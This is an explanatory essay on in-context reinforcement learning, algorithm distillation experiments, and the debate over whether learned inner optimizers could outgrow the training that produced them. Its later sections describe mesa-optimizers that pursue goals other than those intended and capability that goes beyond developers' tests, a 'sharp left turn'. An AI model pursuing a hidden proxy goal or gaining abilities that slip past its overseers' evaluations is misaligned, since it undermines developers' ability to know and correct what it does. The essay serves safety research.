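# How powerful in-context learners are compared with the training that produced them

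## How a network can learn while its weights stay fixed

An in-context learner is a neural network that gets better at a task after its training has ended, by using the experience accumulated in its input. A modest example is a language model that reads a one-line definition of an invented word and then uses the word correctly. A stronger example is a game-playing program that loses its first rounds of an unfamiliar game and wins the later ones, without anyone changing the program in between. This matters for AI safety because developers direct a network's training and can measure the result, but have much less control over what the network later learns in use. One argument for optimism about AI risk is that this later learning is weak, so nearly all of a system's capability comes from training. Whether that is true depends on how such learning works, how much experience it can draw on, and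 how far it can go beyond the training that made it possible.

### Weights and context

A neural network is a large formula that turns an input into an output, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that formula. In a new network the weights are random and the output is useless. Developers run the network on many examples, score its outputs with a loss (a number that is high when the outputs are bad), and apply gradient descent, which shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This process is the outer training. It happens before anyone uses the network, and the weights stay fixed once it ends.

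A network's output depends on its context as well as its weights. The context is the recent input that the network can read when it produces its next output. For a language model this is the text of a conversation, and for a program that plays a game it is the latest observations, actions and rewards. Because the context changes, a network with fixed weights can behave quite differently at the end of a long exchange than at its start.

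The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task into the model's context, such as English words next to their French translations, followed by an unfinished example for the model to complete. The weights stayed fixed, but performance generally rose with the number of examples, and larger models gained more from them. Brown and colleagues described in-context learning as an inner loop, which runs while the network processes a single sequence, nested inside the outer loop of training. They left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one it had met in training.

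In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) define in-context learning much more broadly. They argue that a network needs some in-context learning for any kind of sequence in which the earlier parts help to predict the later ones. This includes working out what "it" refers to in a sentence, as well as learning from reward by trial and error, which is much more demanding.

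That last kind, in-context reinforcement learning, requires a few more terms. At each step of a task, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start to the reset. The return is the total reward earned in an episode, $G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

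Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy by changing weights. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to high returns become more probable. It can then throw the experience away, because the lesson now sits in the weights. An in-context learner keeps the lesson in its context. Its policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

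where $a_t$ is the next action, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $o_t$ for the current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ for the history in the context: the observations, actions and rewards of earlier steps, including those from earlier episodes. During use $\theta$ never changes, while $h$ gains an entry with every step. If the return nevertheless climbs from one episode to the next on an unchanging task, the history has to account for it, as Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out.

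Clearing the context erases what the network has learned from it. A single set of weights can also serve many tasks, each with its own context, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often produces a separately trained network for each task.

### Two ways to produce an in-context learner

A network that can read its own past does not necessarily use it. The outer training has to reward that use, and researchers have two main ways to set this up.

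One way to train a network to learn while its weights stay fixed is to reward it over several episodes of the same task. The developers keep the context when the task resets, and apply an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to the total return across all the episodes. They repeat this with many different tasks. Exploring in the first episode may reduce the reward there, but the information gained increases the reward in later episodes, so the training favours weights that produce exploration early and exploitation afterwards. RL², from 2016, is a well-known early example.

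The other method is to have the network imitate recorded learning. Developers record a reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source algorithm, as it learns many tasks. They then train a network to predict the next action at every point in the records. The network trains only on these records and needs no access to the tasks themselves.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, find it unsurprising that a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm behaves like one. They think researchers still need to explain why training on reward can have the same effect, even though it gives the network no learning algorithm to copy.

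### Algorithm distillation

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, DeepMind, October 2022) introduced the form of imitation that much later work starts from. Researchers were still building on the method in 2026. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) adds a compressed long-term memory, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to tasks in which the agent must also keep some cost within a budget.

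For each of $N$ tasks, the researchers first run the source algorithm from scratch until it has learned the task, saving every observation, action and reward in order. This record, called a learning history, runs from the clumsy early episodes to the competent late ones. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 such histories for their grid-world tasks and 4,000 for a visual maze.

They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the actions in these histories. The loss is

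$$L(\theta) = \sum_{n} \sum_{t} \bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(a_{n,t} \mid h_{n,t-1}, o_{n,t})\bigr].$$

At every step $t$ of every history $n$, the network receives the preceding history and the current observation, and assigns a probability to each possible action. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the action that the source algorithm actually took. With five possible actions, assigning 0.2 to each gives a penalty of about 1.61 per step, while assigning 0.9 to the action taken gives about 0.11. No term in this loss favours high reward, and rewards enter only as part of the history the network receives.

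Training a network only to predict an agent's actions can produce a learner because the agent improves over the history being predicted. Suppose a stretch of that history shows an agent that has stumbled on the goal twice and still misses it about half the time. To predict the next action well, the network must infer from the context how competent the agent was at that moment and what slightly more competent behaviour looks like. Over a whole history, the best predictions therefore track the agent's improvement as well as its final skill. The context has to be long enough to show the improvement, which in practice means spanning several episodes.

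Ma and colleagues derive what a network would do if it minimised this loss perfectly. Writing $x_t$ for the history together with the current observation, and $M$ for a task, they obtain

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid x_t)\, P_{\text{source}}(a_t \mid x_t, M).$$

Such a network would weight each task by its probability given the history, and mix the actions that the source algorithm would take on each task accordingly. The weighting matters when the context holds only part of the experience the source algorithm was learning from. The result applies only to histories that the source algorithm could have produced.

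Full histories are too long for a transformer, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the input length. Laskin and colleagues therefore trained on random segments of the histories, each a fixed number of steps long. Their network had only four layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

Laskin and colleagues start each test with an empty context and draw a task, usually one absent from the training data. The network gives a probability for each action, and one action is sampled from these probabilities. The environment responds with a reward and a new observation, which are added to the context along with the action. When the context is full, the oldest step drops out. The network gets no demonstrations or weight updates, so whatever it learns about the task comes from its own trials. Each test ran for 1,000 episodes in the grid worlds and 160 in the visual maze. The researchers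 trained five networks from different random starting points, tested each one 20 times, and reported the averages.

### Dark Room, step by step

Dark Room, the simplest of the grid worlds, is a 9-by-9 grid with one unmarked goal cell. The agent starts each episode in the centre and has 20 steps. At each step it can move left, right, up or down, or stay put. It observes only its own coordinates. It earns a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and 0 for every other step. The goal stays in the same place across episodes, so what the agent learns about its location in one episode holds in all the others.

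Each possible goal cell makes a different task, which gives 81 tasks. Son, Lee and Kim (2025) re-implemented algorithm distillation in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*. They trained on 90% of the goals and kept the rest for testing, so no training example had its goal in a test cell.

In a hypothetical run, with columns and rows numbered from 1 to 9, the agent starts at (5, 5) and the goal is at (7, 8), five moves away.

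In the first episode the context is empty, so the learner has no reason to favour one cell over another. It moves almost randomly, much as the source algorithm did in its first episodes. It might drift down and to the left, cover a dozen cells and end with a return of 0. It then goes back to the centre.

The context now holds 20 steps, each with a position and a reward of 0, which rules out every cell the agent has visited. A learner that uses this information well searches elsewhere in the second episode. Suppose it goes up and to the right, and reaches (7, 8) on its fourteenth move. The context then contains a reward of 1 for the first time, next to the coordinates where the agent earned it.

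In the third episode, with the same weights as in the first, the learner can take a direct route, reach the goal on the fifth step and stay there. It receives a reward of 1 on that step and on each of the remaining 15, for a return of 16, the maximum for this goal. It can repeat this in every later episode as long as the context still contains a rewarded step.

Luck helped in this run. Twenty moves reach at most 20 of the 80 cells around the centre, so even a search with no wasted steps may need four episodes to find the goal. A learner that remembers only the current episode can carry out such a search only by accident, because each reset would erase its record of where it has been.

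### What the experiments found

Laskin and colleagues used four more environments, each hiding something the agent can discover only by trying. Two of the three source algorithms, A3C and DQN, train neural networks. A3C improves a policy directly, while DQN learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Both ran with many actors, which are copies of the agent that gather experience in parallel for one shared network. The third algorithm, UCB, is a classic rule for choosing among slot-machine levers, or "arms". It favours arms that have paid well or have rarely been tried.

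| Environment | What the agent must discover | Length of an episode | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | One goal cell among 81, with a reward on every visit | 20 steps | A3C, 100 actors |
| Dark Room (Hard) | One goal cell in a 17 by 17 room, with a single reward | 20 steps | A3C, 100 actors |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key and then an invisible door, in 6,561 combinations | 50 steps | A3C, 100 actors |
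| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D maze, from camera images alone | 50 steps | DQN, 16 actors |
| Adversarial Bandit | The best of ten arms | 100 pulls | UCB |

The distilled network learned in context in all of them. In Dark Key-to-Door it came close to the best possible return, although its training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations. The bandit test was further from the training data, because the reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing. The network still did nearly as well as UCB itself.

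To test whether in-context learning depended on the record of improvement, Laskin and colleagues trained the same network, with the same long context, on expert play alone. It mostly failed to learn in context. Its return stayed flat or fell during the test in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. Their explanation is that an expert heads straight for the goal, so its records contain no examples of the searching the network must do when the goal is unknown. The network did improve slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where each episode starts from a random cell and the agent sometimes lands beside the key.

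In a related test, both networks started with a context containing some of the source algorithm's play on a new task, taken from stages ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. The network trained only on expert play improved a little at first, then stayed at about the level of the play it had been given. The distilled network improved on the play from every stage until its own was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the initial play was better.

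The length of the context mattered as much as one would expect from the Dark Room example. The first signs of learning appeared with a context of roughly one episode, which at the start of a new attempt still holds most of the previous one. Near-optimal learning needed contexts of two to four episodes. (The paper's text places this test in Dark Room, while the caption of the figure has Dark Key-to-Door.)

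The number of training tasks also mattered. In Dark Key-to-Door, networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on new ones. Networks trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks showed some, but still performed poorly. The best networks had trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, about 18% and 37% of all possible tasks.

Laskin and colleagues also ran the source algorithm, A3C or DQN, from scratch and compared it with the distilled network that had copied it. The distilled network reached a high return in significantly fewer environment steps, but the source algorithm reached a slightly higher return after enough training. The source algorithm also produced a separate set of weights for each task, while the distilled network used one fixed set for all of them.

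The network learned faster than A3C, the algorithm it was trained to copy, and Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the way they recorded the training histories. A3C ran 100 actors on each task and improved its policy using the experience of all of them. The researchers saved each actor's history separately, so 1,000 steps in one history cover the improvement that took 100,000 steps across all the actors. The network learned to improve at the pace recorded in a single actor's history, and it acted alone at test time.

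This explanation does not cover a source algorithm with only one actor, so the researchers tested that case too. They ran a single-actor A3C on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode. In the resulting 200-episode histories, the agent improved about ten times as much from one episode to the next. On new tasks, the network trained on these thinned histories learned much faster than the A3C agent that had produced them.

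## The argument that inner learners are too weak to matter

Some readers saw the results of Laskin and colleagues as a small working example of an optimizer that training had produced inside a network, which AI safety researchers had worried about for years. Laskin and colleagues had set out to produce a learner, however. The safety researchers worry about learners that appear without anyone intending them and then become more capable than the training that produced them.

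### The worry

An optimizer here is any process that searches for whatever scores well by some measure. Gradient descent is one, because it searches for weights that give a low loss. The weights it finds may make the network run a search of its own, for actions that score well by a measure encoded in those weights. Researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer.

The inner measure need not match what the developers intended, because gradient descent responds only to behaviour on the training data. Suppose a network trains in mazes where every exit is green. A network that seeks exits and one that seeks green things would earn the same score, so training favours neither. The two would behave differently only later, in a maze with a green wall.

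A mismatch like this is more serious if the inner optimizer can also become much stronger after training. People who expect that often point to human evolution. Natural selection shaped the brain slowly, but brains learn within a lifetime, and once people could pass on what they had learned, human abilities grew far faster than natural selection could have added them. By analogy, gradient descent might produce an inner learner that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can. The developers' tests at the end of training would then have measured a weaker system than the one people later used. Some writers call such a jump a "sharp left turn" and expect safety methods that worked before it to fail afterwards.

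In-context learners are relevant here because they can keep improving after training. Many are clearly harmless. A language model that picks up an invented word, for example, is hardly pursuing a goal. In-context reinforcement learning is more concerning because the network gets better at obtaining reward.

### The premises

The optimistic reply is that any such process would be too weak to do what the worry requires. Set out in steps, it runs:

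1. An in-context learner can use only what its context holds and what its fixed weights can compute, so its learning is short-lived.
2. The tasks and data of its outer training limit what it can learn.
3. It rarely does better than what it learned to copy.
4. So almost all of a system's capability comes from outer training, which developers direct.

Conclusion: a learned inner process is unlikely to become a strong pursuer of goals outside developers' reach.

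Premises 1 to 3 each describe a limit, but no single limit establishes premise 4. A learner with a short memory could still be very good at tasks that fit within it. A learner confined to the range of its training could be very general if the training covered most of what people have written down. And a limit on imitators need not apply to networks trained directly on reward, such as RL². The case for premise 4 therefore rests on the three limits combined, unless someone argues for it directly by comparing the resources used in outer and inner learning.

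### A "rounding error"

The AI safety researcher Sam Marks states premise 4 most bluntly. On 1 November 2022, a week after the DeepMind paper appeared, he published *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The DeepMind paper first shocked him because it seemed to be strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer. On a closer look he was unimpressed, mainly because the tasks were so simple and similar to one another.

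In the comments under the post, he discussed in-context reinforcement learning in general. Such a learner can use only the last few episodes, which he thought was enough for extremely simple tasks but far too little for complicated ones. He therefore expected the capabilities it produced to be "a rounding error" compared with those from ordinary training by gradient descent. He also said that the paper had not changed his views much. He would have predicted its results, and would have objected that they revealed little about the method's prospects because the tasks seemed chosen to be solvable with a small context.

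About two years later, a reader asked whether the recent growth in context windows had changed his mind. Marks answered that capabilities from in-context reinforcement learning "are and will be a rounding error" compared with those from training, and pointed out that spending on computation for training had also grown a lot. He thought that computation during use might matter a great deal, citing o1, an OpenAI model that writes a long chain of thought (text it produces for itself and reads back) before it answers. But he did not expect anything resembling in-context reinforcement learning to be an especially efficient way to use that computation.

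This is a forecast, and it sets no threshold above which the effect would no longer count as a rounding error. It is also narrower than premise 4, because it covers only in-context reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem only after pages of working owes part of that success to what it has put into its context since training ended, even if it learned nothing from reward there. Someone could agree with Marks and still think that a good deal of capability appears only when a model is used.

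### What would count against each premise

The first claim in Premise 1 is true by definition, but it does not by itself imply the second, that the learning is short-lived. How long the learning lasts depends on how long the context is, how much the network can compute from it, and whether anything persists after the context ends. For example, a system that saves notes to a file and reads them at the start of its next session carries over some learning even though its weights have not changed.

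The premise would be much weaker if a network with fixed weights kept improving at a hard task for far longer than any single span of experience in its training, especially if it kept the gains after the earliest experience had dropped out of its context. Dark Room cannot provide such evidence, because a single rewarded step contains everything the agent needs to remember. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has described a more demanding test: train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, put linear algebra textbooks in its context, and ask it questions that go beyond the books. He predicts that the model would fail. When he described the test in 2026, he said nobody had run it.

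Outer training limits every in-context learner somewhere, but a loose limit would not be reassuring. So the argument needs a strong version of premise 2, on which the network can learn only close variants of its training tasks. The DeepMind bandit experiment, with its reversed odds, is slight evidence against the strictest version, though the network was still choosing among ten arms. Marks said he would have been much more impressed if a network trained on Dark Room had gone on to learn, in context, a task involving collecting keys and unlocking boxes. He would have taken this as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer running a reasonably general reinforcement learning algorithm.

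Premise 3 is about how well the learner eventually performs, not how fast it improves. The distilled network in the DeepMind experiments beat its source algorithm only on speed. To count against the premise, a learner would have to get a higher return than any agent in its training records, preferably with a strategy that appears nowhere in them. Byrnes has suggested an easy test, which is to stop recording the source algorithm well before it has finished improving, train a network on the shortened histories, and run it in the same environment. If the network's return levels off where the recordings stopped, it has probably learned only what the source algorithm had learned by then. If its return keeps rising, as the source algorithm's would have, the network has learned something about how to improve.

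Premise 4 is harder to test, because "comes from" has more than one meaning. Let $C(\theta, h)$ be a system's performance with weights $\theta$ and context $h$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for an empty context. The gain from learning in use is then

$$\Delta = C(\theta, h) - C(\theta, \varnothing).$$

In the hypothetical Dark Room run, the return rose from 0 in the first episode to 16 in the third, so compared with the first episode, the whole return came from the context. But if the trained weights were replaced with random ones, the return would fall to roughly chance however full the context was, which would attribute all of it to outer training. Both answers are correct, because the shares do not have to add up to 100%.

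Premise 4 is almost automatically true if we compare a trained network with an untrained one, since an untrained network learns nothing in context. But this doesn't remove the worry, which began with how far human learning went beyond natural selection, even though people would learn nothing without the brains that natural selection gave them. The relevant comparison is between a trained network with an empty context and the same network after it has learned in context. Here premise 4 predicts that a system fresh from training can already do nearly everything important that it will ever do. Grid worlds are a poor test of this prediction because their designers hid the goal so that a new agent would start badly. A better test is whether systems in real use become able to do valuable or dangerous things that they could not do at the start, and that the developers' tests had missed.

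### Who accepts what

Marks made a claim about capabilities and did not argue in the thread that AI risk is low. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher writing in 2023, comes much closer to the full argument. He reaches premise 4 without relying on the length of a context. He argues that evolution left nearly all the optimization to learning within a lifetime, while AI developers put nearly all of theirs into outer training. He concludes that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI. However, he thinks very fast progress is still possible if AI systems do AI research or seek out new training data for themselves, and he considers the second riskier.

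Of the three, Byrnes is the most critical of in-context learners and the least reassured by their weakness. He argues that a network with fixed weights cannot reproduce what a weight-changing algorithm does over millions of steps, whether the network was trained on reward or to imitate. In his view, in-context reinforcement learning "has never been demonstrated to exist at all" in the sense he cares about, which is working out complicated new things that nobody has shown the learner. But he expects somebody to eventually build AI that keeps changing its weights as it works, and he expects the danger to come from that AI. He also asks readers not to conclude from his argument that language models are dumb or could never scale to superintelligence.

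| Claim | Marks | Pope | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning in context is short-lived | Accepts it, because contexts hold so little | Does not rely on it | Accepts it, and thinks longer contexts would not help enough |
| 2. Training tasks and data limit it | Accepts it for the DeepMind networks | Holds something similar: new breadth needs new training data | Accepts it: language models can use new concepts fluently only once these are in the weights |
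| 3. It rarely beats what it copied | Takes no clear position | Takes no clear position | Accepts it firmly |
| 4. Outer training supplies almost all capability | Accepts it against in-context reinforcement learning, but allows that computation during use may matter a lot | Accepts it, from a comparison of resources | Largely accepts it for today's language models |
| Conclusion: little danger from inner learners | Does not argue for it | Accepts it as a reply to the evolution analogy | Finds no general reassurance in it |

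The table shows less agreement than a short summary of the argument would suggest. Pope and Byrnes both think that fixed-weight learners are unlikely to run away from their training, but for different reasons, so evidence against one reason does not necessarily weaken the other. Much longer contexts would weaken Marks's reason but not Byrnes's. A large shift of computing resources from training to learning during use would bear directly on Pope's.

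### From weak learners to low risk

All four premises are about capability and the conclusion is about safety, so the argument needs further assumptions. One is that an inner process must gain much of its ability in use before it can be dangerous. But outer training could produce a network that is already highly skilled and pursues the wrong goal, like the network that seeks green instead of exits. Such a network could cause trouble with little or no in-context learning.

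The argument also depends heavily on the words "which developers direct" in premise 4. Developers choose the data, the loss and when to stop training, but they do not necessarily choose what the network ends up pursuing.

The argument also assumes that future systems will work like present ones, with training that ends before use begins. Byrnes rejects this assumption. If a system keeps changing its weights while it works, the limits in premises 1 to 3 no longer apply to it, even if they apply to every in-context learner.

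The capability claim could also be false without leading to much harm. A network that spends a week getting better at maintaining a company's software, entirely in context, would be a powerful inner learner and a counterexample to premise 4, but it might still do just what the company asked. Strong in-context learning makes it more important to know what a system is pursuing, because the tests at the end of training no longer give a reliable upper limit on what it can do.

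## Comparing the optimization power of inner and outer learning

Premise 4 says that outer training supplies almost all of a system's capability. To check this, we need a scale that measures both inner and outer learning. Researchers can use several, and an in-context learner can look strong on one and negligible on another. Pope's argument from evolution, the most developed defence of premise 4, relies on one of these scales.

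### Optimization power in bits

The best-known scale comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, starts from a set of possible outcomes and an order of preference over them. Take the outcome that some process reached, count the outcomes that are at least as good, and divide by the total number of outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that chance:

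$$\text{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{|\Omega|}{|\{y \in \Omega : y \succeq x\}|},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of outcomes, $x$ is the outcome reached, and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ is at least as good as $x$. Every extra bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been good enough. Ten bits corresponds to a result in the top 1 in 1,024, and 20 bits to about one in a million.

In Dark Room, we can treat the cell where the agent settles as the outcome. Only one of the 81 cells gives a reward, so a learner that settles there has exerted $\log_2 81 \approx 6.3$ bits of optimization power. A learner that settles anywhere else scores 0, because every cell is at least as good as one with no reward. Dark Key-to-Door has $81 \times 81 = 6{,}561$ combinations of key and door, so finding both takes about 12.7 bits. A learner that finds only the key gets 6.3 bits, since 81 of the 6,561 combinations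 share that key, and finding the door adds another 6.3.

These figures depend heavily on what we count as an outcome. If we instead count plans, meaning sequences of 20 moves with five options at each move, there are about 95 trillion outcomes. In the hypothetical run described earlier, the goal was two columns and three rows from the start, and only ten plans earn the maximum return of 16. Each takes one of the ten shortest routes and then stays put for 15 steps. By this count, the agent's third episode shows about 43 bits of optimization instead of 6.3, for the same behaviour.

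The optimization power of inner and outer learning is hard to compare because in-context learning selects actions or goal cells, while outer training selects weights. With an empty context, the Dark Room learner has about a 1 in 81 chance of picking the goal. Later it picks the goal every time, so the context supplied about 6.3 bits. We can't calculate the same figure for outer training because nobody knows what share of all possible weight settings produce an equally good learner.

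The single-actor experiment of Laskin and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on the information outer training could gain from the actions in its data. The thinned histories contained 200 episodes of 50 steps for each of 2,048 tasks, or about 20.5 million actions. Each action is a choice among five and carries at most 2.3 bits, so the total is at most about 48 million bits. The network gains 12.7 bits in context when it solves a new task, so outer training could have gained almost four million times as much.

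But developers choose the weights once, and the network then optimizes anew on every task. Yudkowsky makes this point about Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers' work counts as a single piece of optimization, while the program did new work in every game it played. In Dark Key-to-Door, the inner total across all 6,561 tasks is only about 83,000 bits, too few to match the outer total. In a system with a billion users, the inner total might catch up.

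### Effort and experience

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the figure doesn't account for the number of trials. A program that sweeps Dark Room cell by cell and then returns to wherever it found a reward scores 6.3 bits, the same as a much cleverer learner. One reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks. If the two landscapes are the same size, the scores are equal, although the second problem seems much harder. Yudkowsky answered that effort is a separate quantity that depends on the searcher, because a problem that one kind of search can't solve may be trivial for another.

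For learners, dividing the bits by experience makes more sense as a fix than dividing them by time. Dividing by time would make a faster processor count as a stronger optimizer, but as another reader pointed out, running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

In-context learning does well on this measure. In the single-actor experiment, A3C trained for 2,000 episodes, or 100,000 steps, on each task. The thinned histories cover the same improvement in 10,000 steps. Laskin and colleagues say only that the distilled network learns "much faster" than A3C. If it keeps the pace of the thinned histories on a new task, it gains about 1.3 bits per thousand steps, compared with 0.13 for A3C.

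However, A3C needed about 205 million steps to produce the histories, all before the distilled network took its first action. If the network then saves 90,000 steps on each new task, it makes up for those steps after about 2,300 tasks. Dark Key-to-Door has roughly 4,500 tasks that A3C did not use, so using the network on most of them would save steps overall, but using it on only a hundred would not.

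Episodes also differ in how much they reveal about the task. In the hypothetical Dark Room run, the first episode ruled out 12 cells, which cut the possible goals from 81 to 69 and provided only 0.23 bits of information. The second episode found the goal and provided the remaining 6.1 bits. The third episode added no information, but it was the first with the maximum return. An algorithm that learns by making rewarded actions more probable gets little from an episode with no reward, like the first, but an in-context learner can use it to narrow the search.

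The inner learner learns more from each episode, but outer training has far more episodes. Premise 4 is usually a claim about the number of episodes, so it doesn't explain why training would ever produce an inner learner that does much of the optimization.

### A fixed budget

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the paper that introduced the word "mesa-optimizer", offer a simple model of this. Outer training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, and it faces $N$ kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend its bits on tuning the network for each kind directly. Or it can spend some of them on finding a network that does $x$ bits of optimization itself whenever it meets a task. Finding such a network costs $f(x)$ bits, and whatever remains has to cover all $N$ kinds.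 The best choice is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad P - f(x) \ge 0.$$

The important part is the division by $N$, which arises because outer training has to spread its tuning across every kind of task, while the inner optimizer optimizes only for the current task. An extra inner bit is therefore worth adding as long as it requires fewer than $N$ outer bits.

Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified. Suppose, for illustration, the budget is 10,000 bits and $f(x) = 10x^2$, so that stronger inner optimizers are disproportionately hard to find.

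| Kinds of task ($N$) | Best inner power ($x^*$) | Bits per kind from tuning | Total bits per kind | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 600 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| 2,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 5 |

With 20 kinds of task, an inner optimizer is hardly worth having. With 2,000, all 10,000 bits of optimization from training go into producing one, and the network's own search supplies every bit that bears on a particular task. Someone who looked only at training would conclude that the outer optimizer had done nearly everything, while someone who watched the network handle one task would conclude that the inner optimizer had.

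Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It treats $f$ as independent of $N$, on the grounds that a general search procedure looks much the same whatever it is searching for, which they admit is only roughly true. $N$ is also vague, because one can divide the same environment into few kinds of task or many. The computation available at run time also limits $x$. The assumption that seems to favor the inner optimizer most is that the kinds of task share nothing. Real tasks overlap a lot. A network that has learned English grammar for one purpose can use it for thousands of others, so tuning achieves more than the model predicts.

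The model is also about search in general, which need not involve learning. A chess program can examine millions of positions before each move without getting any better at chess. An in-context learner could improve by searching, but it could also improve by using rules of thumb that training has built into its weights. So the model gives a reason to expect more optimization at run time as tasks become more varied, but only an indirect reason to expect strong in-context learning.

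### Pope's argument from evolution

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their model by comparing plants with animals. Natural selection has to find plant behaviour that works across a wide range of conditions, so that behaviour is simple, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do on the spot, and humans are the extreme case. Pope (2023) argues, against people who expect AI to repeat the human leap, that the leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks.

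He starts with a count. Assume conservatively that a brain updates itself twice a second, and that a generation lasts 20 years. That makes

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

updates per person, which Pope gives as about 1.2 billion. In the same period natural selection takes one step, a slight change in how common various genes are. He adds that a brain update probably accumulates more information than a step of selection does.

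For most animals, nearly all of this learning is lost at death. Human culture preserves some of it. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learned were passed on, that would still be equivalent to more than 100,000 updates per generation, compared with one from natural selection. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On his account, brains had always done a vast amount of learning, and human abilities leapt because the results began to accumulate, not because brains suddenly became much better at learning.

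Pope argues that to get the same leap for the same reason, developers would have to give an inner learner billions of times more optimization power than the outer process and then let it run without supervision. He thinks this would be a terrible design even for someone who cared only about capability. He is unimpressed by the results of researchers' attempts to put more of the work into an inner loop. One method, MAML, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and later work got about the same performance with almost all of that removed.

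Laskin and colleagues trained RL² for comparison, and their settings show how much the ratio of inner to outer updates can vary. In Dark Room, an RL² learner kept its context for ten episodes of 20 steps, so its lifetime was 200 steps. Outer training updated the weights every 20 steps, using experience from 256 copies at once. That is about ten outer updates per lifetime, whereas natural selection makes one for every 1.2 billion brain updates.

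Pope clarified what he meant by the inner learner after a critic objected that in-context learning is much faster than gradient descent. He said he had been comparing evolution with the brain's rule for changing its own connections. The closest thing to that rule in AI is gradient descent, so the counterpart of evolution is the developers' search for good network designs and training settings. In-context learning is a level below both, and his comparison doesn't include it.

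The count shows that there is no untapped billionfold gain in optimization power between the developers' search and gradient descent. It doesn't cover the gap between gradient descent and in-context learning, which Pope judges separately. He thinks the two are comparable in efficiency, within about a factor of ten. He also thinks in-context learning is unlikely to produce an explosion in general ability by itself, because it doesn't change the network's underlying distribution of outputs. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from the arithmetic about brains.

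### Replies to the argument

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, thought Pope's conditions were far too strict. He asked why the inner optimizer would need billions of times more power, when being better at whatever matters might be enough, and why a developer would have to create it deliberately. Pope answered that he had listed the conditions for a leap with the same cause as the human one, not every way AI could go wrong. Mowshowitz conceded that he had missed this distinction, but still could not see why the parallel should depend on a difference in power of nine orders of magnitude.

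They also disagreed about whether the human leap is evidence of anything. Pope put his view in terms of probabilities. How much an observation should change our minds depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{human leap} \mid \text{inner learners generally leap})}{P(\text{human leap} \mid \text{they do not})}.$$

People who cite evolution as a warning put the probability of the leap close to 0 if inner learners have no general tendency to run away, so they treat the leap as very strong evidence for that tendency. Pope puts this probability close to 1, because throwing away so much learning and then starting to keep it would cause a leap with or without the tendency. On his estimate, the likelihood ratio is also about 1, so the leap is not evidence about AI.

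Mowshowitz replied that if human abilities had instead grown slowly and steadily over millions of years, and people had remained devoted to spreading their genes, surely everyone would find that reassuring about AI. He concluded that what actually happened must be at least somewhat worrying. Pope said that the hypothetical world would contradict almost all of his models of how optimizing processes gain capabilities. If Pope's account of the cause is correct, I expect both are partly right, because what happened would then have been nearly certain on either view. Seeing it would barely change the odds, even though its absence would have changed them a lot.

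Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, doubts that Pope's account of the cause is correct. Animals were passing on what they learned through teaching and imitation long before humans existed. In some parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and these neurons seem suited to copying behaviour. If keeping more of each generation's learning was such an easy gain, it is strange that it took so long to evolve when animals already had these abilities.

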